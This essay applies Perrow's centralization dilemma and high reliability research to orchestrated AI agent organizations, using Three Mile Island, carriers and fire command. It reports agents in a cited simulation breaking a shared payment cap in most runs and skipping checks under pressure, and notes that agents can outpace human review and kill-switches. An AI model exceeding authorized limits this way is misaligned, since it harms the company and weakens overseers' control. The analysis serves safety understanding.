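# Perrow's centralization dilemma and organizations of AI agents that work at machine speed

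## Complexity, coupling and organizations made of AI agents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow described the centralization dilemma in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of a paper he wrote on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them, because small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can step in. An organization that runs such a system needs central control to react quickly and local judgment to work out what has gone wrong, and Perrow doubted that it could have both.

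Companies now give work to groups of AI agents, which are language models that act on computer systems with little human involvement. The agents work fast, and one agent at the top can revise the plan for all the others in seconds. That speed might help resolve Perrow's dilemma, or it might make the dilemma worse because failures also spread faster.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

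Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or expected, or that are hard to see. Even a system with many parts can be simple in this sense, or "linear" in Perrow's terms, if each part affects only the next one in line.

Perrow (2001), in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, listed the features that make a system complex. One is the common-mode connection, where several parts depend on the same thing and fail together when it fails. *Book Review*, a detailed summary of the 1984 book for a university course, gives the example of a heat exchanger that carries heat from one subsystem to another. When it breaks, both subsystems go wrong at once, and operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together. Complex systems also have feedback loops. A chemical plant may use waste heat from a late stage to warm an earlier one,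 so trouble in the late stage spreads back to the earlier one. Another feature is indirect information, where operators must infer the state of the system from instruments that measure something else. The list also includes closely spaced parts, interacting controls, few possible substitutions and a limited understanding of the process.

Even a small share of nonlinear interactions can cause trouble. According to *Book Review*, perhaps 90% of interactions are linear in the systems most prone to accidents of Perrow's kind, compared with 99% in safer systems.

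Tight coupling is the absence of slack between parts, so that a change in one quickly and unavoidably affects others. Slack means spare time, resources or alternatives that let a system absorb a failure before it spreads. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps must come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little to spare in supplies, equipment or people. For example, a chemical reaction runs at its own pace, and operators often cannot store the half-finished product while they decide what to do. After a failure, people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise a substitute, but those in a tightly coupled one have only the buffers and backups that its designers built in advance.

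Perrow drew the two dimensions as a chart with four cells. A dam is linear and tightly coupled. Its failures are easy to understand, but nobody can stop them from spreading from one part to others. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, the combination that worried him. An assembly line is loosely coupled, and it is linear because a fault in the middle of the line will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Its departments, courses and committees affect each other in unplanned ways, but a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or retract a mistaken decision.

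The chart has no units on its axes, and some placements are open to argument. One passage of *Book Review* treats the assembly line as tightly coupled, because a line that does not react promptly to a fault produces a long series of defective goods. The dimensions may also not be fully independent. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argued in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that tight coupling itself produces interactive complexity, because it gives each part many close links to others.

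A system's position on the chart can also change. Perrow noted that air traffic control was more tightly coupled until technology made it feasible to keep aircraft further apart and in narrow lanes. He later recommended modules as a general method. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012), he described designers expecting some parts to fail and dividing the system so that a failure in one module does not cascade into the next.

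### Three Mile Island

A system accident, or "normal accident", happens when several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. Perrow contrasted it with the far more common component failure accident, in which failures follow one another in a sequence the designers anticipated.

Perrow's model case was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. It began when pumps in the plant's secondary cooling system stopped, probably because about a cup of leaked water had set off a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but their valves had been closed since maintenance work two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve was closed, but the light showed only that the signal to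 close had been sent. According to *Book Review*, all of this took thirteen seconds.

Cooling water escaped through the open valve for 140 minutes. The operators had no instrument that showed the water level over the reactor core, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. They relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, and that level was high. They cut back the emergency water to keep the tank from filling completely, and the core overheated. More than half of it melted. Perrow wrote that three of the four failures had happened before, and that the operators would easily have handled any of the four on its own. The person who saw what was wrong had only just arrived, about two hours into the accident.

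The NRC lists worker errors among the causes, along with equipment malfunctions and design problems. Perrow objected to findings of worker error. The operators had cut back the water as they were trained to do, and no designer had imagined that steam in the system could mislead them about the water level. The NRC overhauled training afterwards, which is the remedy if the operators were at fault. But if the fault lies in the structure of the system, training will help only with the accidents that somebody has already thought of.

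System accidents are rare even by Perrow's count. US nuclear operators filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. He estimated that a tenth of these described accidents and that 5% to 10% of those were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, nearly all of them minor. He did not count Chernobyl, Bhopal or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as system accidents, because people there had made large, avoidable mistakes.

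### Agents, orchestrators and machine speed

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the agent's work as a loop in which it plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Ordinary software around the model, called the "harness", turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new text. The loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that gives one answer and stops. It lets an agent try a different approach when the first fails, but it also lets an early error carry over into every later step.

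An agent organization is a set of AI agents with divided roles, channels of communication and rules about who decides. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task, assigns the parts to worker agents and combines or corrects their results. The orchestrator works out the division itself, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for jobs whose parts nobody can list in advance, such as restructuring a large body of code. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for such delegation, several widely used programming tools support this arrangement, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists other forms alongside the orchestrator with its specialists, including swarms that solve problems jointly and task forces of autonomous agents.

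Much of this design follows from the limited size of a language model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at a time. Instructions, messages and tool outputs all take up space in the window, and models tend to lose track of a task as the text gets longer. Designers therefore give each worker its own window. The orchestrator receives the worker's result without the reasoning behind it, as *SemaClaw* (2026) describes, so its own window does not fill up with other agents' details.

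The separation leaves the orchestrator with a broad view but little detail, and each worker with a detailed view of only a small part of the work. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes an orchestrator that sends out workers to write formal mathematical proofs. Each worker can see the instructions, notes and files that the orchestrator attaches, but not the orchestrator's conversation. The notes can include a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples. Without the list, a worker could spend its time trying to prove one of them.

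"Machine speed" means that agents act and affect each other faster than a person can read what they did. The agents need not be fast by computer standards. A dozen agents that each take half a minute per step will still outpace a conscientious supervisor. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who must process large volumes of intermediate actions that appear faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency measures such as kill-switches and rollbacks may be ineffective with agents, because some of their actions cannot be reversed.

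### A database run by agents

A hypothetical company leaves the operation of its main database to a small organization of agents. A capacity agent adds servers when the database slows down. A cost agent removes servers the company doesn't need. A routing agent decides where traffic goes, and an orchestrator oversees all three. Joe Vaccaro, a vice president at the network company Cisco, invented the three agents and their outage in SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026). The orchestrator and the figures that follow are also invented, but do not come from his article.

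Suppose each server can answer 1,000 queries a second, and each agent must keep the load under 80% of capacity. Four servers are handling 3,600 queries a second, and the database slows down. The capacity agent adds four servers, and the load falls to 45%. The cost agent and the routing agent then read that figure at the same moment. The cost agent judges that there are too many servers and removes three, while the routing agent judges that there is room for more traffic and brings in 2,400 queries a second from an overloaded neighbouring system.

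| State of the database | Servers | Queries per second | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone acts | 4 | 3,600 | 90% |
| After the capacity agent adds four servers | 8 | 3,600 | 45% |
| If only the cost agent then acts | 5 | 3,600 | 72% |
| If only the routing agent then acts | 8 | 6,000 | 75% |
| If both act | 5 | 6,000 | 120% |

Each agent checks its own step against the rule, and each step passes, but the steps together leave five servers with 20% more work than they can handle. Queries pile up and time out, the company's applications resend them, and the load grows until the servers crash.

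This case has several of Perrow's features. Two agents depend on the same reading, every action changes the numbers on which the others act, and the reading indicates spare capacity only indirectly because it leaves out what the other agents are about to do. But the case does not quite fit his definition of a system accident, which requires several failures, because nothing failed until the end. Dulac and colleagues note in a footnote that accidents can also happen when parts that all work as intended interact unsafely.

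Ordinary automation already produces outages of this type. Vaccaro cites one at Amazon's cloud service in 2025, in which a delayed program overwrote a newer configuration with an older one just as a second program was running its clean-up. He says both programs were working correctly. His job at Cisco covers "assurance", so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger. He gives no example involving AI agents in the article.

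Some experimental evidence on agents comes from a calmer setting than a failing database. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a customer service department in which five agents with different roles dealt in turn with the same customer. Each could pay compensation up to its own limit, and a shared cap applied to the total. The agents could look up earlier payments, but they still broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs. All ten language models tested broke it, although the best did so in only two of six runs. Under stronger performance pressure, the agents paid out more and checked the payment history less often.

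The simulation was built to bring out such failures, so the rate is weak evidence of how often they occur in real companies. After a repair to the workflow's controls, none of 20 further runs with one model broke the cap. A program can check the cap because it is a written rule, but in the database example nobody had thought to write a rule about removing servers and adding traffic in the same minute.

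The orchestrator might catch the problem without such a rule. It receives three reports: four servers added, three idle servers removed, and traffic moved to where there was room. Each looks fine on its own. The orchestrator can see the danger only by combining them, and by then the servers may be down. The routing agent is closer to the fault and will be among the first to detect that queries are timing out. It could send its traffic back immediately, without asking anyone, but it doesn't know about the missing servers, and the neighbouring system was overloaded to begin with. Should the orchestrator or the agent nearest the fault decide what to do, and how quickly?

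## Perrow's argument that no authority structure fits both conditions

Perrow asked the same question about human organizations, and in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* he described two camps. Some organization theorists thought the people closest to a disturbance were best placed to deal with it. Other theorists, and many engineers, thought these people could neither act fast enough nor understand enough. They wanted designers to automate as many tasks as possible and managers to tell the operators what to do.

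Perrow found this conflict throughout the US space program. In Project Mercury, the first American crewed spaceflight program, designers were at the top of the hierarchy, ground controllers in the middle and the astronaut at the bottom. Alan Shepard could fire the thrusters that steadied his capsule and press a button to abort the flight in an emergency, though engineers could have automated the abort too.

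Perrow thought that each camp was right about some systems. His argument has four premises:

1. A tightly coupled system needs central authority, where one decision-maker with a view of the whole tells the parts what to do. Its processes are fast and follow a fixed order, and only the top sees the complete state of the system.
2. An interactively complex system needs local authority, where those closest to a problem may act on it without asking first. Only they can make sense of unexpected interactions between small failures.
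3. An organization can hardly have central and local authority at the same time.
4. Some systems are both tightly coupled and interactively complex.

If all four hold, the organizations that run such systems can hardly have the authority structure they need. Perrow did not claim to have proved this. In *Accidents, Normal* he called it "difficult, and perhaps impossible" for a system to be centralized and decentralized at once. In the book he recalled going over the problem endlessly and wrote that "we could not find a way to have both". That failure is a reason to doubt that a way exists, but someone else might still find one.

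Perrow was also writing about people, who read slowly, can attend to only a few things at once and often pass messages along slow channels. Parts of his argument depend on those limits, but others would hold for any decision-maker, however fast, because some information exists only at the scene and some interactions are not in anyone's model of the system.

### Authority in the four cells

*Can software learn from nuclear power?*, an essay that applies Perrow's book to software, summarizes how he matched authority to each combination of coupling and complexity. Central authority suits tightly coupled systems. It also works for linear systems, because people understand them well enough to run them by following set procedures. Loose coupling allows local improvisation, and complexity requires it.

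| Kind of system | Examples from the chart | Authority that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and tightly coupled | Dams, rail transport, power grids | Central |
| Linear and loosely coupled | Post offices, most manufacturing | Either |
| Complex and loosely coupled | Universities, research firms | Local |
| Complex and tightly coupled | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, military early warning | Central for the coupling, local for the complexity |

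A dam's operators can follow written orders, and a university can let a department solve its own problems. Only complex, tightly coupled systems need both central control and local discretion.

Perrow found that organizations running risky systems usually erred on the side of centralization, and he attributed this to the preferences of designers and managers. He granted that immediate, centralized responses to failures had advantages, but he worried that people would accept highly centralized, authoritarian organizations for the sake of safety.

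### Why tight coupling calls for central authority

Fast processes favor central authority because operators who obey an order at once do not spend time debating it. Asking the top for a decision does take time, so operators can act even faster if somebody wrote the order down in advance. Perrow counted the procedures manual among the "orders from on high".

This need for speed depends partly on how slowly people think. According to *Book Review*, a system is not tightly coupled if everything in it happens slowly "on the scale of human thinking times." A faster decision-maker might therefore have plenty of time to think during a process that is too fast for people.

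But thinking faster does not give an organization a spare pump, a second method or a different order of steps. During the Three Mile Island accident, operators kept the coolant moving with two pumps not designed to cool the core. One failed quickly and the other lasted for days. A decision-maker who understood the accident within a millisecond would have had the same two pumps to work with.

Perrow's other reason for central authority was that only the top has a complete view. This is partly because channels are slow and attention is limited. People lower down would have the same view if they could receive and absorb all the information. But sharing information does not settle who acts. The cost agent and the routing agent in the database example read the same figure and still overloaded the servers through their combined actions. Any group of decision-makers needs a person or a rule to prevent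 such a clash. Even a rule as simple as taking turns would be a form of central authority, like the procedures manual, because it binds everyone from above.

People at the top may also see less than their position suggests. *Normal Accidents* describes a false alarm at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. A faulty 46-cent chip made the equipment report incoming missiles to some command posts but not to others. Staff at headquarters knew what the equipment was supposed to send, but they had no way to monitor what it actually sent. Officers still recognized the alarm as false, because neither the satellites nor the radar had picked up a launch. When the alarm recurred three days later, they recognized it as false in less than three minutes.

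Headquarters could reject the alarm because it received information from several independent sources. It could not see the faulty message because nobody had installed a monitor, so reading faster would not have helped.

### Why complexity calls for local authority

Perrow wanted operators to be free to diagnose problems themselves and disregard the manual, without orders from remote authorities who lacked daily experience of the system. He had seen chemical plant operators override the central automatic controls, separate parts of the plant and shut the affected parts down by hand.

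Operators close to the equipment have an advantage over central managers partly because no human manager can read every gauge or listen to every operator. Managers therefore rely on summaries, which leave out the small details that cause system accidents. A central decision-maker that could read every measurement in full would miss fewer of these details.

A faster central planner would still miss whatever nobody measured. At Three Mile Island, a repair tag hid an indicator light. Somebody in the control room could have lifted the tag, but a distant manager relying on instruments would not have known it was there. A central planner also relies on a model of how the parts affect each other. If the model leaves out a connection, the plan will be wrong however fast the planner works.

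People near the fault can be just as confused. Perrow wrote that in complex systems the interactions are usually "incomprehensible for some critical period of time". Often nobody can see the interactions, and anyone who does may not believe what they see.

Perrow gave the example of the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, a tanker that scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. Oil leaked into the pump room and from there into the hot engine room, where it gave off a gas that exploded. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. Later, trained firefighters opened a door, met a series of explosions and gave up on that part of the ship. They thought the oil was still producing explosive gas, but the explosions came from three small tanks of leftover gas stored just inside the door. Both the crew and the firefighters misunderstood the problem, even though no one was closer to it.

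At Three Mile Island, too, someone who had only just arrived saw what was wrong. According to *Book Review*, operators make a tentative guess and compare the next few readings with it. If those fit, they forget that the guess was tentative, and later readings that contradict it seem mysterious. Someone who has been at the controls from the start may therefore be less able than a newcomer to see the problem. *Book Review* attributes this to the way the human mind works, but an AI agent that carries an early error into its later steps can go wrong in the same way.

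Perrow's claim that *only* lower-level operators can understand such interactions is therefore too strong. A weaker, more defensible claim is that people at the scene can sometimes discover things that no instrument shows, and can try something and see what happens.

People can sometimes contain a failure without understanding it. Dulac and colleagues point out that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Similarly, a central decision-maker can order a shutdown without knowing the cause of a problem, provided that the system is safe once it stops. A nuclear reactor is not safe right away, because its fuel keeps producing heat after an emergency shutdown ends the chain reaction, and operators must remove that heat for days.

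### Can an organization have both?

Perrow gave less support for his claim that central and local authority exclude each other. They clearly conflict when one person must both obey without question and use independent judgment about the same action at once. But an organization can divide its decisions. It might let operators diagnose a fault and isolate equipment, but let only senior managers restart the plant.

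Chemical plants seemed to Perrow to combine centralization and decentralization in some way. He expected this to be a continuous and expensive problem for them, though he admitted that he did not know the industry well enough to say. If he was right, an organization can combine the two, but doing so is expensive.

Much of the difficulty comes from training and habit. Operators drilled in unquestioning obedience will find it hard to improvise, and those used to using their own judgment will find it hard to stop on command. *Book Review* makes the same point about whole organizations, where attributes that serve one need are likely to hinder the other. A decision-maker that could switch instructions instantly would avoid this problem. Some people may manage this too, according to researchers who study high reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very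 few serious accidents.

A faster or more flexible decision-maker would still need a rule for whose command counts when an operator wants a valve open and the center wants it closed. If the operator prevails, the center cannot guarantee a coordinated response, but if the center prevails, the operator's diagnosis helps only when the center accepts it. The organization could change the rule to suit the situation, but someone would then have to recognize which situation it is in, which is the hard part in a system accident.

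### Perrow's remedies

Perrow thought that better training, quality control and design experience would make system accidents rarer without ending them. Where an accident could kill hundreds of people or contaminate large areas, he wanted society to abandon the system, scale it back sharply or redesign it to be more linear and loosely coupled. In 2012, he still held that existing nuclear plants should close because nobody could divide them into modules or decentralize them.

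Redesign usually makes a system less efficient. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow compared Canadian reactors, reportedly safer and more forgiving, with the far more efficient American ones. The American design came from the navy, whose reactors were smaller and did not have to produce a huge output continuously. Power companies sought economies of scale by enlarging the design to a size he considered unsafe. Other changes looked easier. For example, he saw no engineering need to store spent fuel in pools on top of the reactors.

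Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, recommended splitting complex, tightly coupled systems into units joined by monitored links, though he accepted that the result would be less efficient. People inside a unit can then use their own judgment, because most of their mistakes will stay there. The center can watch the links and cut one without knowing exactly what has gone wrong behind it. As a result, central and local authority apply to different decisions, and fewer decisions need both.

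The method is limited by how well the designers know the links. On the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, the pump room and the engine room were separate, but a shaft ran between them, and the oil leaked through the seal around it.

In the same article Perrow advised designers to plan safety devices from the start, because devices added later cause a disproportionate share of accidents. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that an advisory committee had insisted on as a safety measure broke loose in the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow also said organizations should appoint people to raise doubts, reward those who report errors and, most important, give outsiders a larger role in investigating accidents. These measures may help people find a dangerous interaction before it causes an emergency, but they do not settle who decides during one.

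Decentralization does not always reduce output. Perrow noted in 2012 that the small independent textile firms around Philadelphia in the 19th century made up an industry as large as New England's, with its huge integrated mills. But the comparison is of limited use for reactors, because the Philadelphia firms made different, more expensive fabrics and none of them had to respond to a failure within seconds.

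### Objections to the classification

The dilemma matters only for systems that really are both complex and tightly coupled, and critics doubt that Perrow identified them correctly.

Perrow raised one of the objections himself, in a footnote admitting that he might have judged complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often each kind of system had accidents. If air traffic control caused few accidents, for example, he might have decided that it "must" be fairly simple and loosely coupled, and then looked for evidence. Because his scheme had grown out of the cases, he saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity". Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, quote the footnote and suggest avoiding the problem by judging each system by its engineering design rather than its industry.

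Because of this circularity, the chart is not evidence that complexity and coupling cause accidents. Perrow proposed testing the scheme on new systems with more rigorous concepts. He later cited work by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, who measured both properties in the petroleum industry. He judged that their work supported and extended his theory, though he was not a neutral judge. The objection applies less to the dilemma, which concerns what follows *if* a system is complex and tightly coupled. Still, anyone who applies the dilemma to a new kind of organization needs to measure the two properties without starting from the accident record.

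Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow defined his terms vaguely and relied on examples and a long list of features. Engineers distinguish several types of coupling, such as coupling in time, control, data and structure, and the type affects who should decide. Two departments that share a database but work slowly are coupled through data and have time to consult each other, whereas a reactor whose pressure is rising is coupled in time, and its operators may not have time to consult anyone.

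Contrary to their expectation, Leveson and colleagues also found no pattern of more accidents in complex, tightly coupled industries than in others. No nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and commercial aircraft had a very low accident rate, but mining, which Perrow considered fairly loosely coupled, has always been dangerous.

Much of this is consistent with Perrow's theory, which concerns only system accidents, and he expected those to be rare. He thought mining accidents were mostly component failures, and described a worker in a uranium mine who died under a reversing bulldozer, a death that involved no mysterious interaction. Leveson and colleagues also count chemical plants among the manufacturing plants whose high accident rates contradict the chart, but Perrow had put them in a different cell, the one for complex and tightly coupled systems.

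But if system accidents may be arbitrarily rare, as these replies imply, a long safe record can never count against the theory, and the theory gives little help in deciding whether a particular plant is too dangerous to run.

The most damaging objection may be that Perrow classified whole industries at once. According to Leveson and colleagues, he classified space missions as complex and tightly coupled, although spacecraft designers favor conservative, loosely coupled designs. He may also have generalized from American nuclear power, where one basic design prevailed for political reasons. Engineers usually have considerable control over how complex and tightly coupled their designs are, so an organization may face the dilemma because of its own design choices.

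Perrow could accept this, since redesign was one of his remedies. He and the engineers disagree mostly about how often redesign is feasible. Dulac and colleagues complain that he considered only one engineering solution, redundancy, which tends to add complexity. They argue that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. Perrow thought that some processes cannot work without complex interactions, and that owners often choose complexity and tight coupling because they are cheaper. Where the engineers are right, owners can avoid the dilemma by paying for a simpler, decoupled design.

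How tightly coupled a system is also depends on where its boundaries are drawn. Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would fail together and disrupt many other systems. Many did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. This was partly because of extensive repairs beforehand, but Perrow also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. A power plant can be tightly coupled inside and only loosely coupled to the systems around it, so its operators may face the dilemma even if the wider economy is loosely coupled.

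### Coupling that changes over time

Scott Snook of the US military academy at West Point found that a system may not stay in one cell of Perrow's scheme. He studied a 1994 accident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. According to Roberto (2008), in *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen*, Snook could not tell from the scheme whether the organization responsible for the no-fly zone was tightly or loosely coupled, and he concluded that it had shifted between the two. Such a system may be loosely coupled most of the time and become rigidly interdependent in rare situations, which are also the dangerous ones.

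Snook called the process behind the accident "practical drift". As Perrow retells it in *Normal Accidents*, the fighter pilots, the helicopter units and the radar plane's crew had each departed in small ways from the written procedures. These departures saved time or solved minor problems, and the system operated safely every day for over three years. But each group had adapted separately, and on the day of the accident their habits were incompatible. The radar crew said they knew of no friendly helicopters in the area, and the helicopter crews could not receive the fighters' signals. The fighter pilots flew past for a closer look and mistook the helicopters for Russian aircraft.

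Local authority partly explains why coordination failed. Each group used its own judgment, as Perrow recommended for complex systems, and nobody on the ground or in the air could foresee the failure. Stricter central control might have kept the groups coordinated, but it would also have prevented adaptations that the operation probably needed. Perrow remarked that large organizations could probably not function without such adaptations.

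In 1984 Perrow had already described an everyday mishap in which a system turns out to be "suddenly more tightly coupled than we had realized". Snook's finding makes the problem of authority harder, because an organization that chose local authority for its normal state may need central authority at short notice. The hypothetical database changes this way within a minute. It starts with enough slack for either agent to act alone, but has none left once both have acted.

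## How carriers, control rooms and fire crews combined central and local authority

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that seemed to combine central and local authority, a combination Perrow thought hardly possible. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she began the work with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, and that Karl Weick of the University of Texas soon joined them. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the power grid of Pacific Gas & Electric, a California utility.

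The carriers operated under the most extreme conditions. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes young crews launching and landing jets on a short, moving runway among fuel and live bombs. Half the officers left each year, and almost the whole crew changed about every forty months. Even so, the researchers thought the crews came close to their goal of making no errors.

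### Three patterns of authority in one crew

In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, La Porte and Consolini (1991) found that the same people worked under three patterns of authority, depending on conditions.

| Pattern | What sets it off | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | A normal workload | Superiors, through ranks and written procedures |
| High-tempo | A heavy workload that changes quickly | Whoever has the skill and the latest information, whatever their rank |
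| Emergency | A specific danger that the crew has prepared for | Each person within a role rehearsed beforehand |

When many aircraft must take off or land within a short time, senior officers defer to experienced enlisted specialists. Air traffic controllers do something similar when traffic builds up. Colleagues gather around the busiest screen to look for conflicts and make suggestions, and supervisors advise more than they command. Nobody has to announce the change, because everyone can see the workload. If a fire breaks out on the flight deck, the crew go straight to emergency tasks they have practised many times. When the pressure eases, they return to their routine.

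A senior officer suggested that Rochlin and his colleagues think of these patterns as "overlays" on the formal organization. Many officers changed roles numerous times in one day of flying. The units usually settled the next day's flight plan themselves by arguing it out in person and by phone, and appealed to a superior only in the rare cases when they could not agree. Rochlin and his colleagues thought the fixed ranks helped, because officers who were not constantly competing for position had less reason to hoard information.

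These crews practised both obeying and improvising, and could switch between them, which answers Perrow's worry that people drilled in obedience will find it hard to improvise. But someone still has to recognize which situation the crew is in. That is easy with a rush of aircraft or a fire, but it was hard at Three Mile Island, where the instruments misled the operators. Drills also help only with emergencies that someone has anticipated.

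### Training people to reach the same decision

Weick (1987), in *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability*, argued that an organization can centralize in advance by giving everyone the same training, drills and stories. People come to share the premises behind their decisions, such as what counts as a danger and which goal matters more when two conflict. Because they share these premises, they can act in a crisis without asking first, and their separate decisions still fit together.

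Suppose two deck crews lose contact with their commander while an aircraft is approaching. If both have learned that a clear landing area matters more than the launch schedule, both will stop preparing launches and clear the deck without an order, and each can predict that the other will do the same. A shared premise like this can also cover situations that the writers of a procedures manual didn't anticipate.

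The Navy put much effort into such training. Rochlin and his colleagues found that schools on shore taught only the basics and that the crew learned the rest on board. A typical officer was learning his own job while training his juniors and preparing for his next post. Long-serving petty officers carried their experience from ship to ship, and sailors passed on lessons as "sea stories". Constant turnover even seemed to help, because it forced the crew to keep teaching and made them less complacent.

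One carrier lost two weeks of preparation to budget cuts and had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea. The crew managed, but the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment. This supports Weick's view that the training matters, although the difficulty of the exercise may have added to the risk.

Shared premises can also lead everyone to make the same mistake. The operators at Three Mile Island had all learned to keep the pressurizer from filling up, and they acted on that lesson while the core overheated. A bad premise is a common-mode failure because it affects everyone who learned it.

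People who share premises may still not know what others are doing at the moment, which is how two agents with the same rule overloaded the database. Carrier crews avoided such clashes partly by talking constantly. Rochlin and his colleagues noticed that people involved in a landing kept up a stream of reports and confirmations over several channels. Experienced listeners hardly followed the words, but they reacted almost at once to anything out of place.

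This mattered most for the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft. Crews had to set four separate engines for the speed and weight of each plane, and as many as a dozen people around the ship might be monitoring the settings. The carrier *Enterprise* had made 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, without a recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole US fleet had made six or seven serious errors of this kind in twenty years. Crews did not have to report errors that someone corrected in time, so nobody knows how often the people monitoring prevented a loss.

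### A command structure that grows with the fire

Fire crews face a different problem, because they often start with only a few people at the scene and no organization large enough for the fire. Bigley and Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, studied how a large county fire department dealt with this. California fire agencies had developed the Incident Command System in the 1970s after struggling to work together on large wildfires.

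The first officer to reach the fire takes command and at first does every management job alone. As more crews arrive, the commander delegates some of these jobs. One person may run operations, another planning and a third supplies, while crew leaders take charge of separate parts of the fire. A more senior officer who arrives later gets a briefing before taking over. As the fire dies down, the commander closes these posts and sends crews home.

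Bigley and Roberts found that authority could also move without a change in rank. Someone with special knowledge of a problem, such as a chemical in the building, might temporarily direct the work on it. Firefighters could depart from standard methods that did not suit the conditions, as long as they kept to the commander's goals. If the whole approach was failing, the commander could pull the crews out and reorganize them.

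The commander needs a current picture of the whole fire, while each crew needs a detailed picture of its own part. Crews therefore report changes that affect others, and the commander warns them about dangers they cannot see. For example, a crew inside a building may not know that the roof above it is weakening, while someone outside can see the roof but not the people trapped on the second floor.

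This arrangement settles much of the question of whose order counts, because there is one commander at a time and each crew leader has a defined area. But appointing people, briefing them and passing on command takes time. A fire that spreads over an hour allows for that. The failures at Three Mile Island combined in thirteen seconds, too fast for anyone to set up even the smallest structure of this kind, although the next two hours would have left time to call in people with a fresh view.

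### What the field studies can prove

Researchers in this tradition mostly watched people at work and interviewed them. Rochlin and his colleagues followed two carriers through training and across the Pacific, under a total of four captains. One of the researchers also observed a third carrier's first sea trials. They called their findings preliminary and did not claim a complete overview.

A few cases are enough to refute the claim that *no* organization can combine central and local authority, but not to show that the combination made the carriers safe. Leveson and colleagues object that the researchers picked organizations with good safety records and then looked for what they had in common. Without studying organizations with bad records, the researchers could not tell whether those organizations used the same practices. If crews that often crash aircraft also defer to their specialists,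 deference does not explain why other crews are safer.

The label "high reliability" also has problems. Roberts reserved it for organizations that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that one could imagine a catastrophe in every second of a dangerous activity, so almost any organization still in business would qualify. They prefer to compare accident rates for a given activity over the same length of time, and they write that the rate for carrier landings is relatively high.

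Visitors may also overestimate how much freedom operators have, because a sailor who overrules an officer is more memorable than hundreds who follow the procedure. *The price of success?*, a survey, found that operators had little discretion. That result fits Weick's theory better than the idea that crews make up their own rules, since people who share premises will often choose the action the organization wanted anyway.

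### Slack and well-understood work

Leveson and her colleagues also deny that the organizations faced Perrow's dilemma. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with few, controlled links between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can usually delay flights or send aircraft elsewhere. These organizations had slack, so they could allow local decisions that would have been dangerous in a tightly coupled system.

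These organizations also understood their work unusually well. La Porte and Consolini wrote that such organizations make decisions with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Dulac and his colleagues contrast this with the Space Shuttle, whose managers had issued more than 3,000 waivers allowing it to fly with unresolved problems in its most critical parts. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the Shuttle's fuel tank during launch, but they still did not fully understand why.

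The argument is stronger for air traffic control than for carriers. Rochlin and his colleagues agreed that controllers deliberately stay far from the limits of safety, but they thought carriers came closer to those limits than anything else they studied. They also doubted that anyone fully understood a carrier, since no single person knew every task and its place in the sequence. The *Carl Vinson* had tried to introduce a computer system that would have needed almost complete knowledge of the ship's operations, and the researchers thought it nearly impossible to collect that knowledge without a special effort. The crew as a whole may have had nearly all of it, but it was scattered among thousands of people.

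It is less clear how carriers would do without their peacetime slack. In war, a captain may not be free to postpone flights in bad weather. Dulac and his colleagues found no statistics comparing accident rates in peace and war, so they relied on individual cases, including the cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner and the *Enterprise* running aground. They count the grounding as evidence of the effects of combat, but according to Rochlin and his colleagues, it happened off San Diego, perhaps partly because the ship was taking part in an unusually difficult exercise. The grounding may show that a good crew does worse under strain, but it is not evidence about combat.

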